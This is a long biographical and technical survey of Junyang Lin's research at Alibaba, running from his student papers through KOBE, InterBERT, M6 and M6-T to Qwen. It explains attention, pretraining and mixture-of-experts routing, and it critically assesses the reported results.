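# Junyang Lin's research at Alibaba, 2019 to 2026

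## Who Junyang Lin is, and the ideas behind the work

Junyang Lin (林俊旸, Lin Junyang in Chinese order; born 1993) is a Chinese artificial-intelligence researcher. He worked at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud-computing company, from 2019 to March 2026, and when he left he was technical lead of Qwen, the company's family of language and multimodal models. He first worked on software that wrote product descriptions for online shoppers, then on the very large M6 models of 2021, and then on Qwen, so the papers he co-authored cover much of Alibaba's development of large models. The wider interest in his work comes from Qwen. According to Caixin's *In Profile* (2026), users had downloaded Qwen models more than a billion times by March 2026 and had built over 200,000 derivative models from them, which puts Qwen among the most downloaded model families in the world.

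Lin has since founded Pragmatik Labs, a Shanghai company that works on agents, which are models that carry out tasks through software tools or machines. Dina's *Qwen lead starts Pragmatik Labs with Shanghai state money* (2026) lists the internet company Tencent and a state fund among its backers. By November, investors valued the company at $5 billion, according to a Bloomberg report cited in TechNode's *Ex-Qwen chief's Pragmatik Labs raises funding at $5 billion valuation* (2026).

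### Education and posts at Alibaba

Lin was born in 1993, earned a master's degree in linguistics at Peking University, and joined Alibaba in 2019 (Zhang, 2026, *Qwen AI Head Quits*). The other press accounts are consistent with these details.

Sources disagree about Lin's first degree. *Tech Chief of Alibaba's Qwen Team Abruptly Steps Down* (2026), from Shanghai's City News Service, says it was a bachelor's in computer science. Caixin says it was in English, as does the business site 36Kr, which also names the University of International Relations in Beijing. Caixin's claim appears in an AI-generated digest below its profile of Lin. The digest would be weak evidence on its own, because it also gives conflicting years for Lin's resignation, 2024 and 2025.

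Lin's posts do not name the degree, but they suggest it was in a language subject rather than computer science. On GitHub, the code-sharing site, Lin mentions having majored in linguistics. In August 2026 Lin wrote on X that "i studied linguistics because my friend recommended pragmatics to me" (pragmatics is the study of how context shapes meaning), and that the move to computational linguistics came later, which a computer-science graduate would be unlikely to say.

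His student papers also support this, though a little more weakly. *Learning When to Concentrate or Divert Attention* (Lin, Sun and colleagues, 2018) lists his first affiliation as Peking University's School of Foreign Languages and his second as a computational linguistics laboratory in the university's school of electronics and computer science. The second affiliation may be the source of the rival version. Both date from his master's years, so they don't establish what he studied before then. English is the better-supported answer and probably the right one.

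Lin first worked at Alibaba's research institute, DAMO Academy (short for Discovery, Adventure, Momentum and Outlook). Caixin reports that he was an algorithm engineer in its intelligent computing lab, working on language processing for uses such as search and recommendation. In late 2022 Alibaba moved DAMO's language and vision teams into Alibaba Cloud, a business that rents out computing power and sells AI services, and formed Tongyi Lab from them. Zhou Jingren, the cloud unit's chief technology officer, headed the lab during Lin's time there. The lab included the Qwen team, which Lin came to lead.

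In 2025 Lin reached P10, one of the highest grades on Alibaba's scale for technical staff. A P10 is a senior specialist, but doesn't necessarily manage many people or set strategy. Zhang calls Lin the youngest P10 technical lead at the company, while City News Service says Lin was one of the youngest. Neither cites a company record, so "one of the youngest" is the safer description.

### The ideas behind the models

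Lin's student work is a convenient introduction to the basic ideas because the systems were small. The 2018 translation paper describes a Chinese-to-English program trained on 1.25 million sentence pairs. Lin and colleagues ran it on an NVIDIA 1080Ti, a gaming graphics card.

Before a language model processes text, software cuts the text into tokens and gives each one a number. In the 2018 system, a token was a whole word, and the vocabulary held the 30,000 most frequent words of each language. That covered about 97.4% of the Chinese text and 99.7% of the English; the remaining words had no tokens of their own. Later models mostly avoid this problem by cutting rare words into pieces, so "unhelpful" might become "un", "help" and "ful". Tokens also measure how much processing a model does. Developers who use Qwen3, the 2025 generation of Qwen, can limit the number of tokens it uses for reasoning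 before it answers, according to *Junyang Lin*, a conference biography from AI Engineer.

Each token then becomes a list of numbers, called a vector. These numbers are parameters. Training starts them at arbitrary values and repeatedly adjusts them to make the output slightly less wrong. The 2018 system used vectors of 512 numbers, so a table with one vector for each of 30,000 words holds 30,000 × 512, or about 15.4 million, parameters. The largest M6 model, three years later, had 10 trillion parameters.

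A token's vector means little until the model has taken the neighbouring words into account. In "the lamp fell because it was loose", the vector for "it" has to pick up something from "lamp". Attention is the calculation that does this. From each token's vector the model computes three new ones: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the query of "it" with the key of every token in the sentence, which gives a score for each, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The new vector for "it" is the average of all the values under those weights. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Knowledge-Based Personalized Product Description Generation in E-commerce*, the paper on Alibaba's product descriptions, write the whole step as

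softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where Q, K and V stack up the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of the vectors.

In their 2018 paper, Lin and colleagues studied how sharply a translation system should focus its attention, a question motivated by linguistics. A content word such as "nuclear" usually has one counterpart in the Chinese sentence, so most of the attention weight should go to that counterpart. A function word such as "to" or "from" often has none, and its translation depends on the grammar of several words at once. Ordinary attention treats both kinds of word alike. Lin and colleagues divided the attention scores by a number called the temperature, which the system reset for every word it produced. If three Chinese words have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the top word gets 67% of the weight at a temperature of 1, 87% at 0.5 and 51% at 2. In the version they reported, the temperature could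 range from ¼ to 4, depending on the word in progress and on what the system had attended to just before.

The method raised the average BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 34.91 to 37.85 on four Chinese–English test sets. It also did better than systems with a fixed temperature in a separate English–Vietnamese test. The temperatures changed as the theory predicted, rising for "to" and "from" and falling for "nuclear". But the best competing system in the Chinese–English comparison had already reached 36.97, so the improvement over other people's work was less than one point. The paper also includes no test against the Transformer, though it acknowledges that many already regarded the Transformer as the best design.

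The 2018 system added attention to an older kind of network that processes a sentence word by word. The Transformer drops the word-by-word pass and relies mainly on attention. Each layer runs several attention calculations in parallel, joins the results, and then passes each token's vector through a small network. Since attention by itself ignores word order, the model also adds a signal for each token's position. For the product-description system, Chen and colleagues stacked six layers to process the product's title and two to write the description. Qwen's language models have many more layers, in a single stack used for both reading and writing.

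That system learned one task from about 2.1 million examples. In pretraining, a model first learns to predict the next token in a huge and mixed body of text, without being trained for any particular task. If the text is "the lamp is made of resin" and the model gives "resin" a probability of 2% after "of", training adjusts the parameters so that the probability is slightly higher next time. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these single predictions, so three tokens at 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 give 0.09. Pretraining raises these products across the entire collection. To predict well, a model has to learn grammar, facts and some ability to reason, though nobody labelled any of these in the data.

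A newly pretrained model continues text, which doesn't always produce a useful answer. Given "What is resin?", it may well produce "What is varnish?", because questions on the web often come in lists. Developers correct this in post-training by showing the model questions paired with good answers and training it to answer similarly. People at Alibaba later disagreed about how closely the pretraining and post-training teams should work together, and Lin favored closer integration.

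Training on worked examples is limited because someone or something has to supply the answers. Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score the model's own answers. If a model attempts 17 × 24 eight times and a checking program finds the correct answer, 408, in three attempts, training makes the steps in those three more probable and the steps in the other five less probable. The method suits mathematics and programming, where a machine can easily check the result. It also works for agents, whose score can depend on whether a program passed its tests or a booking went through. It is harder to apply to essays, because they have no simple check and a flawed scoring rule can reward the wrong thing. On his homepage, Lin describes his interest as the step from models with convincing output to systems that reason, act and improve through interaction with the world.

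A Transformer can process other kinds of data besides words. In one common design for a multimodal model, a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is divided into 196 squares of 16 by 16, and another network turns each square into a vector of the same length as a word's. Attention can then run across both words and squares, so the model can link the word "lampshade" in a question to the squares that show one. Sound can be added in a similar way, and some models also produce images or speech. Adding a new kind of data can make a model worse at text, because the same parameters must now serve more purposes. According to AI Engineer, Lin has stressed that new modalities must not weaken a model's language and reasoning ability.

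Once training ends, a model is a file of parameters and a fairly short program to run it. A company can keep the file on its own computers and sell access, or publish the file, which makes the model "open weights". A developer can download a small open-weights Qwen model to a laptop, run it without an internet connection, and train it further, for example on a firm's repair manuals. This further training produces a derivative model of the kind that Caixin counted. Alibaba published the parameters of many Qwen models but not their training data, so outsiders can use and alter the models but cannot rebuild them from scratch. Press reports usually call Qwen "open source", which is a loose use of the term.

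### The main works

The *Junyang Lin* page on the bibliography site dblp lists 144 preprints. Lin is the first of four authors on *Global Encoding for Abstractive Summarization* (Lin, Sun and colleagues, 2018) and the last of twelve on a Qwen paper about multimodal search from January 2026. The last author is often a senior member of the team, but the position gives little information about who did which part. The table includes only works that mark a step in the research, and its 2025 entries are the six that Lin selected for his homepage. In the table, "mixture of experts" means a design in which each token passes through only some of the model's parameters.

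| Year | Work | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | *Global Encoding for Abstractive Summarization* | A filter on the source text that reduces repetition in automatic summaries |
| 2018 | *Learning When to Concentrate or Divert Attention* | Translation with an adjustable focus of attention |
| 2019 | KOBE | Personalised product descriptions for Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site |
| 2020 | InterBERT | A model pretrained on images together with text |
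| 2021 | M6, M6-T and M6-10T | Multimodal and mixture-of-experts models, up to 10 trillion parameters |
| 2022 | OFA | One model and one input-output format for many image and text tasks |
| 2022 | Chinese-CLIP | A model that matches images with Chinese text |
| 2023 | *Qwen Technical Report* | The first report on the Qwen language models |
| 2024 | Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 | The next generations of open-weight language models |
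| 2025 | Qwen3 | Dense and mixture-of-experts models with adjustable reasoning |
| 2025 | *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* | A change to the attention calculation inside the Transformer |
| 2025 | *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* | Reinforcement learning that weighs whole answers instead of single tokens |
| 2025 | Qwen3-Coder | Models for programming with tools |
| 2025 | Qwen-Image | Image generation |
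| 2025 | Qwen3-VL | Models for language and vision |
| 2026 | Qwen3.5 | The last Qwen generation released before Lin left |

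## Product descriptions and the first image-text model, 2018 to 2020

### Student papers at Peking University

Lin's first papers came out of Xu Sun's language-processing group at Peking University. Several of them address a weakness in the networks of that period, which wrote one word at a time, relied heavily on the words they had just produced, and had little information about the sentence as a whole. Later models passed these papers' scores long ago, but the papers still show the problems clearly.

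Two months before the adjustable attention temperature, Lin, Sun and colleagues (2018) had tried a more elaborate remedy in *Deconvolution-Based Global Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*. They added a second decoder (the part of a network that produces the output), which made a rough sketch of the whole English sentence at once, as a grid of word vectors. The ordinary decoder then drew on the sketch through attention. The average Chinese–English BLEU score was 37.73, 0.12 below that of the temperature method, which used only one adjustable number per word. The temperature method also scored higher on English–Vietnamese, by 29.12 to 28.47.

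*Global Encoding for Abstractive Summarization*, which Lin and colleagues presented at the 2018 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, is about repetition in machine-generated summaries. Given a news sentence about the Palestinian party Fatah choosing Mahmoud Abbas as its presidential candidate, a standard system produced "fatah officially officially elects abbas as candidate for candidate". In translation, attention can move along the source sentence because most output words have a counterpart there. A summary leaves out most of its source, so attention has no comparable guide and the model can easily repeat a high-scoring word.

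Lin and colleagues filtered the source text before the decoder attended to it. An older kind of network first read the text in both directions and produced a vector h for each word. A second network passed over short windows of neighbouring words to pick up phrases, and attention then related each position to all the others. This gave a new vector g for each word. The last step was

h̃ = h ⊙ σ(g)

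where σ squeezes every number in g into the range from 0 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors number by number. If part of h is (0.8, −0.5) and the filter has the values (0.9, 0.1) there, the result is (0.72, −0.05): the first number survives and the second almost vanishes.

The team trained the system on 2.4 million posts from the Chinese site Weibo with their summaries, and separately on 3.8 million English news sentences with their headlines. They scored it with ROUGE-2, which measures how many pairs of neighbouring tokens a summary shares with a human-written one. On the Chinese data, the filter raised the score from 23.1 to 26.9, while the best earlier system scored 24.2. On the English data, the filtered system scored 18.0 against 17.6, and the two systems tied on single words. Repetition in the English summaries fell to about the level of human headlines. One example used a report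 that an Americano at Starbucks costs 75% more in China than in the United States. The standard system produced "Starbucks China Americano in China", and the filtered one gave the price difference.

Lin is the first author of all three papers, each of which has four to six authors. In student papers with that many authors, being listed first is fairly good evidence that he did most of the work.

### KOBE: descriptions for a particular shopper

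Qibin Chen of Tsinghua University and colleagues, including Lin, published KOBE, the system that wrote product descriptions for Taobao, in March 2019, before Lin joined Alibaba that July. The paper lists Lin under both Peking University's School of Foreign Languages and Alibaba Group, with a university e-mail address. He was probably working at the company as a student, perhaps as an intern. A note marks Lin and Chen as equal contributors. The six authors also include Zhou Jingren, who later headed Tongyi Lab.

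A Transformer given only a product's title tends to write vague copy that would suit anyone. KOBE therefore also took as input the aspect of the product to stress, the category of shopper the text was for, and some outside knowledge.

The paper's main example is a Chinese-style resin lamp, shown to a shopper in the category "housewife" who is interested in its function. The system has one vector for "function" and one for "housewife", and it adds their average to the vector for each word of the title. The vector for "lamp" therefore carries information about the shopper before the title goes through the Transformer layers. The team also tried inserting the labels as extra tokens in the title, or as a special first token of the description, but adding the average gave the best BLEU score.

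Meanwhile, a program looks up the title's words in CN-DBpedia, a large Chinese knowledge base, and picks five matching entries at random. For the lamp, one of them is that resin is transparent. A separate stack of six layers processes these facts. The system then scores how closely each title word relates to each word of the facts. It uses the scores to give each title word a weighted average of the facts relevant to it, and to give more weight to the title words most closely tied to the facts. Finally, the decoder writes the description, keeping the ten most probable partial versions at each step. With the aspect set to "function", the output mentioned the lamp's transparency and soft light. When the team changed the aspect to "appearance", it described a hand-carved lotus pattern instead.

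Training needed these labels for every pair of title and description in the data. Sellers and content producers had written over two million pairs between November 2013 and December 2018, too many to label by hand. For the aspects, a program sorted 1,254 adjectives into three groups by comparing their vectors with those of the words "appearance", "texture" and "function", then labelled each description by the group it was closest to. The shopper categories were harder, because few descriptions had enough clicks to show who liked them. The team trained a classifier on 143,154 similar texts with at least 100 clicks each, and used it to guess which of 24 categories each description belonged to. The classifier was right 81% of the time on texts like those it had learned from, so perhaps a fifth of the category labels in KOBE's training data were wrong.

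Chen and colleagues measured each input's contribution by removing inputs one at a time. The scores below are listed in the reverse order, from the title alone to the full system. The last column shows the number of distinct four-word sequences in the output relative to the title-only system, because the paper's tables disagree on the units and only the ratios are reliable.

| Inputs | BLEU | Variety of wording |
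|---|---|---|
| Title only | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Title and aspect | 7.6 | 1.2 |
| Title, aspect and shopper category | 8.2 | 1.4 |
| All of these and outside knowledge | 7.6 | 1.9 |

Outside knowledge made the wording much more varied but lowered BLEU by 0.6 points. This is not surprising, because BLEU penalizes true facts that the seller never mentioned. In the abstract, Chen and colleagues claim a 9.7% improvement in BLEU. That figure matches the version with the labels added to the title as extra tokens, which scored 7.9, rather than the full system (about 6%) or the best version without outside knowledge (about 14%).

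The gain from the labels should also be discounted somewhat. In these tests the program derived the aspect and the shopper category from the same human description that it then used to score the output, so the labels gave the system a hint about the answer. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and argue that it imitates real use, where the shopper's profile would supply the labels. The setup is reasonable for testing whether the system follows its instructions, but less so for testing whether it writes better.

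Human judges, who did not know which system had written each description, rated KOBE only slightly higher than the title-only system. On a scale from 1 to 5, KOBE scored 3.95 against 3.78 for fluency, 3.80 against 3.67 for overall quality, and 3.79 against 3.73 for diversity. The diversity scores were close even though the automatic count of different phrases had nearly doubled. The paper doesn't give the number of judges or descriptions, so it's hard to know how reliable even these small differences are.

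None of the tests checked whether a description was true of the product. In one of the paper's examples, KOBE used a single title to describe a desk to a "housewife" as a children's desk with safe, environmentally friendly paint, and to a "geek" as a computer desk in rubberwood with plenty of storage. Chen and colleagues present this as a success in adapting style, but the two descriptions give the desk different uses. Other researchers were working on accuracy at the time. A 2019 system from Chan and colleagues, which the survey *Information Discovery in e-Commerce* (2024) covers alongside KOBE, tied each description to the product's keywords to keep it factual.

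Alibaba used KOBE in "Guess You Like", the recommendations on the front page of Taobao's mobile app. Chen and colleagues give no figures for clicks or sales there, so the commercial effect is unknown. They released the code and the data set, TaoDescribe.

### InterBERT: adding the picture

KOBE generated product descriptions without using the products' photographs, which carry much of the information on a shopping site. In March 2020, *InterBERT* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2020) presented a model pretrained on images and text together. Lin is the first author and shares equal credit with An Yang, then an intern from Peking University. The name refers to BERT, a Transformer that Google released in 2018. BERT learns by filling in hidden words from the text on both sides.

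Researchers had already extended BERT to images in two ways. Some models put words and image features through a single network, which mixed them thoroughly but could make the model worse at handling text alone. Others, including ViLBERT, kept two networks and connected them with layers in which words attended only to the image and the image only to words. InterBERT combines both ideas. Its first 12 layers process words and image features together, so a word can attend to the rest of the sentence and to the picture in the same step. Two separate six-layer stacks then process the results, one for the text and one for the image. The shared layers have the same form as BERT's, so the team could start them from BERT's trained parameters.

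Pretraining used about 4.8 million image-caption pairs in English and consisted of three tasks:

- In masked segment modelling, the model predicts hidden runs of one to three words. With only "lamp" missing from "a resin table lamp", the neighbouring words nearly give the answer away. With "resin table lamp" missing, the picture becomes useful.
- Masked region modelling does the same with objects in the image. Boxes around objects often overlap, so a hidden object can leak through its neighbours. The program therefore also hid any box whose overlap with the chosen one was more than 0.4 of the area the two covered together. For two boxes of 100 square centimetres that share 60, the ratio is 60/140, or 0.43, and both disappear.
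- Image-text matching asks whether a caption belongs to a picture. In the later version of the paper the mismatched pairs are deliberately hard: the team selected them with a measure of shared wording that gives more weight to rare words.

The main test was to find the right photograph for a caption among 1,000 images from Flickr30K, a standard collection. After further training on that collection, InterBERT ranked the right image first 61.9% of the time, against 58.2% for ViLBERT. Without the further training, its lead was much larger, 49.2% to 31.9%. The harder mismatched pairs account for about six points of that 17.3-point lead. Some of the rest may come from the data, because InterBERT, unlike ViLBERT, was pretrained partly on COCO, whose hand-written captions resemble Flickr30K's.

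InterBERT scored 54.9% on questions that required both an answer about a scene and the right reason for it, effectively tied with ViLBERT at 54.0% and VL-BERT at 54.2%. When Lin and colleagues skipped the image-text pretraining, InterBERT's score dropped to 40.3%, so pretraining mattered far more than the choice among these designs.

The separate stacks were meant to protect the model's ability with text, and the evidence for this benefit is better. On eight English language tasks, BERT averaged 82.0, InterBERT 81.8, and a version with only the shared network 80.0. Most of the roughly two-point gap between InterBERT and the shared-only version comes from two of the eight tasks, but it is in the direction expected from the design. Lin was still concerned about protecting text ability in the Qwen years.

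The team also trained a Chinese InterBERT on 3.1 million product photographs and titles from Taobao, and called it the first pretrained image-text model for Chinese. They tested it in Taobao's recommendations. For each item in a shopper's history, the system retrieved the five items with the most similar vectors, and a separate program ranked the candidates. One group of shoppers received extra candidates from InterBERT and another from a text-only BERT model. Each group made up at least 5% of traffic for at least a week, and nothing else differed between them. Lin and colleagues report that InterBERT did better on click-through and showed shoppers a wider range of product categories, but they don't give the size of either gain in their conclusion. A later image-and-text method on Taobao, *MIM* (2025), raised click-through by 14.14%. Its design was different, so this result is only weak evidence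 about InterBERT, though it suggests that product images were worth pursuing.

InterBERT's main weakness was that it never processed a whole picture. An object detector, Faster R-CNN, first drew boxes around the things it recognised and turned the contents of each box into a vector. InterBERT received only these vectors and the positions of the boxes. Its training could not correct the detector, so anything the detector missed, such as a fabric's weave or the writing on a label, was largely lost. The detector for the English model had been trained on everyday scenes, and the team had to train another for Taobao's product photographs. This second detector recognised 33 categories of object and supplied at most 16 boxes per image. The detector also had to be run on every picture before pretraining could begin, which takes a great deal of computation with hundreds of millions of images.

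By 2020, Lin and his colleagues had one system that wrote product descriptions without using photographs and another that matched photographs with titles but did not generate text. Both relied on Taobao's many listings, and in both the gains came from combining text with shoppers' interests, encyclopaedia entries or images. Their next project, M6, combined text generation and image input in one model and used plain patches of the image instead of detected objects. The team used InterBERT as one of the baselines for M6.

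## M6: from 10 billion to 10 trillion parameters, 2021

A team from Alibaba and Tsinghua University introduced M6 in March 2021. The name is short for "Multi-Modality to Multi-Modality Multitask Mega-transformer". The model took Chinese text, images or both as input and produced Chinese text. Lin, Rui Men and An Yang were equal first authors. Yang had worked on InterBERT as an intern.

By October the M6 family had grown from 10 billion parameters to 100 billion, 1 trillion and then 10 trillion. The 10-billion-parameter model was dense, but the larger ones were mixtures of experts, which use a small share of their parameters on each token. The thousandfold growth in parameters is therefore a poor guide to how much the models improved.

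### One network for images and text

To train M6, Lin, Men and colleagues (2021) assembled 292 GB of text and 1.9 TB of images, which they called the largest Chinese collection for pretraining. About 94 billion of its 112 billion tokens were plain text from web pages, encyclopaedias, forums and question-and-answer sites. The other 17.5 billion accompanied 60.5 million images, three quarters of which came from ordinary web pages. Product listings supplied 8 million images and only half a billion tokens, so M6 depended much less on shopping data than its predecessors.

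The team removed very short texts, sentences that a language model rated as improbable, and sentences containing words from a list covering pornography and certain political issues. For web pages, they paired each image with the text around it, which often doesn't describe the image.

InterBERT had relied on a detector to find objects in each photograph. When the M6 team ran a detector on a million product photographs, it found fewer than five objects in over 90% of them, and the objects overlapped heavily. For M6, the team instead shrank each image to 224 by 224 pixels and divided it into a four-by-four grid. ResNet-50, a pretrained image network, turned each of the 16 squares into a vector. This kept parts of the picture that a detector might miss, but the grid was coarse, since a single vector represented all the detail in a square of 56 by 56 pixels.

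M6 also used one stack of layers both to encode its input and to generate text. Encoding works better with access to the whole sentence, but when generating text, the model must not have access to words it has yet to produce. M6 therefore restricted which tokens could attend to which. Its input consisted of the image, a damaged copy of the text, and the complete text. Tokens in the image and the damaged copy could attend to everything in those two parts. A token in the complete text could attend only to those two parts and the words before it.

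Take a photograph of a lamp with the text "a resin table lamp". The damaged copy might read "a ___ lamp", where a single blank stands for "resin table". To predict "table", the model can use the photograph, the damaged copy and the words "a resin". Since one blank can hide a run of any length, the model also has to work out how many words are missing. By leaving out parts of the input, the team got four training tasks from the same network:

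| Image | Damaged text | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Repair the text with help from the picture |
| Yes | No | Write a caption |
| No | Yes | Repair the text alone |
| No | No | Predict each next word |

### Tests of the dense models

The team built two dense versions of M6. M6-base had 327 million parameters in 24 layers, and the larger model had 10 billion in 50 layers, with vectors four times as long. On the first test, which used questions about photographs, an ordinary baseline Transformer scored 66.8%, M6-base 71.0% and the 10-billion-parameter model 74.7%.

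People judged the answers to only 200 questions, so each improvement amounts to about eight questions, and chance alone could shift a score by roughly six points either way. The scores for particular kinds of question are even less reliable. On counting, the three models scored 41.9%, 45.2% and 48.4%, which would fit 13, 14 and 15 correct answers out of 31. In the version for the KDD data-mining conference that August, Lin and colleagues suggest that pretraining may help with numerical reasoning, but one extra correct answer is hardly evidence of that.

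Without further training on such questions, M6 could name the Great Wall and the Forbidden City from photographs and add a few sentences about them. It failed on simpler questions, such as the colour of someone's clothes. Lin and colleagues attributed this to the loose connection between web images and the text around them. That explanation is reasonable, since a page about the Forbidden City will name it many times but seldom mention the colour of visitors' clothes.

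In the second test, the models judged whether a short query matched a picture of a clothing product. M6-base was right 90.2% of the time and InterBERT, a model of similar size, 81.8%. Lin and colleagues attribute the gain to image patches. Patches probably helped, since the detector found so little in these photographs. But M6 also had a new network design and much larger and more varied training data, and the test didn't separate the effects of these changes. The task was also fairly easy. Half the pairs were true matches, so guessing would score 50%, and the false pairs used randomly chosen queries instead of the deliberately confusing ones that had helped train InterBERT.

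Annotators scored product captions for 100 images on a scale from 0 to 5. For faithfulness to the picture, which nobody had measured for KOBE, the baseline scored 2.58, M6-base 3.05 and the 10-billion-parameter model 3.50. All three scored between 4.45 and 4.70 for grammar, so the larger model's main advantage was that it described the product more accurately.

Lin and colleagues compared the 10-billion-parameter M6 on text alone with CPM, a Chinese language model of 2.6 billion parameters, without training either on the particular tasks. M6 did better at classifying news headlines, by 72.7% to 70.3%, but worse at choosing the right idiom to fill a gap, by 65.3% to 68.5%, despite having almost four times as many parameters. This may be partly because the test cut passages off at 256 tokens. The team also suspected too little pretraining. M6-base had gone through all the data at least once,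 but because hardware was limited, the 10-billion model had processed only about 30 million samples, each a stretch of text with or without an image. Its idiom score was still rising as it processed more.

The team also trained M6 to produce images. A separate network turned each product photograph into a sequence of codes, and M6 learned to predict these codes from the product's title, much as it predicted words. After training on 1.8 million pairs of titles and photographs from Taobao, it could draw items that didn't exist, such as high heels in military camouflage. The paper shows examples but no scores. Clark (2021), in the AI newsletter *Import AI 239*, called M6 a "decent" 10-billion-parameter model and noted the breadth of tasks it could handle. That assessment seems fair for the dense versions.

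### How a mixture of experts works

In a dense model, ten times as many parameters means roughly ten times as much computation for every token. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017), by Shazeer and colleagues at Google, showed that a mixture of experts was a practical way to avoid this, and later researchers adapted it to the Transformer. In a Transformer layer, a mixture of experts replaces the feed-forward network, which follows attention, with many parallel networks of the same form, called experts. Each token goes to only a few of them.

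A small component called the router makes the choice. Fedus, Dean and Zoph (2022), in *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning*, give the usual calculation. The router multiplies the token's vector x by a table of parameters W, which gives one score per expert, and softmax turns the scores into weights p, as it does in attention. The layer keeps the k experts with the largest weights and adds up their outputs:

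p = softmax(Wx)

y = Σ pᵢ Eᵢ(x), over the k chosen experts

Here Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i. Suppose the router gives four experts scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. The weights are then 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. With k = 2, the result is 0.64 times the first expert's output plus 0.24 times the second's, and the model does not run the other two experts for this token.

The weights also allow the router to learn. The choice between experts is all or nothing, so without weights a tiny change in the router's parameters would usually have no effect that training could measure. Because each output is multiplied by its weight, training can raise the first expert's weight slightly above 0.64 if that expert's output helped. Nobody assigns subjects to the experts, so any specialisation comes from this process.

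The extra parameters still have to be stored somewhere. Engineers spread the experts over many graphics processors (GPUs), so at each such layer the tokens' vectors travel to the GPUs that hold their experts and back again. The machines run most efficiently when each expert handles a batch of fixed size, but nobody knows in advance how many tokens will choose it. Engineers therefore set a limit, the expert capacity:

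C = (kT / N) γ

T is the number of tokens in the batch, N is the number of experts, and γ is a margin, usually above 1. With 64 tokens, 8 experts, k = 1 and γ = 1.25, an even split would give each expert 8 tokens, and the margin raises the limit to 10. If 16 tokens choose the same expert, it processes 10 and skips 6. The skipped tokens' vectors go on to the next layer without that expert's contribution. The other seven experts have room for 70 tokens but receive only 48, and the program fills the empty places with padding. A larger margin means fewer skipped tokens but more wasted computation and communication.

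Lin and colleagues used this design for the 100-billion-parameter version of M6. It kept the 24 layers and short vectors of M6-base and added layers with 1,024 experts. The team compared it with the dense 10-billion model by log perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns higher probability to the correct next tokens. The dense model scored better, with 2.253 against 2.297, but took about twice as long.

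According to a footnote in the paper, this comparison was uneven. The dense model had already been trained on plain text, and its initial loss was only about a third of that of a randomly initialised model. Given this head start, the mixture of experts may have been better than the figures suggest.

The hardware may have favoured the 100-billion model, which ran on 128 NVIDIA A100s. The conference paper lists 96 V100s, an older and slower GPU, for the dense model. If the timing came from those machines, some of the saving was due to the faster chips. The result makes it plausible that using experts saved time, but "about half" is not a reliable measure of how much.

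### M6-T: balancing the experts and reaching a trillion

*M6-T* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, May 2021) tested which parts of this design mattered. Yang, Lin and Men again shared equal credit, this time with Yang listed first. Most tests used a small model with 1.4 billion parameters, five layers and 32 experts per layer.

They began with the uneven use of experts. Most developers discouraged it with a balancing loss, a penalty added during training. In Shazeer's version, the penalty depends on the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the experts' loads divided by their mean. The coefficient is zero when all experts get the same number of tokens, and 0.38 in the example above, where 16 tokens choose one expert and the other 48 are spread evenly.

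Yang and colleagues trained one model with a balancing loss and one without, for 500,000 steps each. The loss made the load more even, and the coefficient fell to about 0.3 at every layer. Without it, the load stayed uneven, and in some layers became more uneven as training went on. But the balanced model had a worse log perplexity, 2.694 against 2.645 for the other model, and also did worse at predicting product captions.

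A likely reason is that the penalty sometimes steers a token away from the expert best suited to it. *The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), a survey, warns that a balancing loss may harm performance and that developers have to tune its strength. M6-T compared only a model with the penalty and one without it, so a weaker penalty might have done no harm.

The M6-T paper seems to have been right about the drawbacks of the balancing penalty, but its wider claim, that imbalance itself may not matter much for quality, has held up less well. According to *A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), the router prefers experts that have had more training, so those experts get still more and the rest stay undertrained. For its V3 and V4 models, the Chinese company DeepSeek balanced the load without a penalty. It added a small bias to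 each expert's score and adjusted it to steer tokens towards underused experts, without interfering with the rest of training. Lin's team left the penalty out of M6-10T, but the Qwen team used a balancing loss again for Qwen3 in 2025.

The number of experts per token made a bigger difference. Moving from one expert to two lowered the small model's perplexity on captions from 9.72 to 8.77, and using four lowered it to 8.28. A perplexity of 9 is roughly equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among nine equally likely tokens. But the usual program selected the top experts one after another, so using more of them slowed training.

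The team's answer was expert prototyping, which divides the experts into k groups, called prototypes, and gives each group its own router. The routers work in parallel, each picking the best expert in its group for the token, and the layer adds up the results. With eight experts in two groups of four, each token goes to one expert in each group. This is slightly more restrictive than ordinary top-2 routing, because a token whose two best experts are in the same group can use only one of them.

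The team often held each expert's capacity at the level for k = 1 to keep computation constant. In the example with 64 tokens, the experts have 80 places in total. Choosing two experts per token creates 128 requests, so at least 48 go unfilled. The table shows perplexity on product captions, where lower is better.

| Model and capacity | One expert | Top-2 | Top-4 | Two groups | Four groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
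| Small, capacity grows with k | 9.72 | 8.77 | 8.28 | 8.73 | 8.39 |
| Small, capacity fixed | 9.72 | 8.84 | 8.52 | 9.24 | 9.41 |
| 10 billion, capacity fixed | 6.97 | 5.73 | – | 5.64 | – |

With fixed capacity, prototyping was clearly worse than ordinary routing in the small model, and four groups were worse than two. In the 10-billion-parameter model, prototyping was slightly better. It also cut the time per training step in that model by about 5% compared with top-2 routing, from 493 to 467 milliseconds, but saved no time in the small model. Yang and colleagues conclude that the method suits larger models. The results are consistent with this, but the margin over top-2 is small and comes from a single model size.

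The paper ends with a one-trillion-parameter model trained on 480 V100 GPUs, each with 32 GB of memory. Google had used 2,048 cores of its own chips for models of comparable size. Memory was the main obstacle. AdamW, the usual training method, keeps four numbers for every parameter: the parameter itself, its latest gradient (the direction in which to adjust it) and two running averages. At four bytes each, these take 16 TB for a trillion parameters, more than the 15.4 TB available across the 480 GPUs. The team switched to Adafactor, which stores the averages in compressed form, but training was less stable. It broke down at the default learning rate, so they halved the rate and made the initial parameters ten times smaller than usual.

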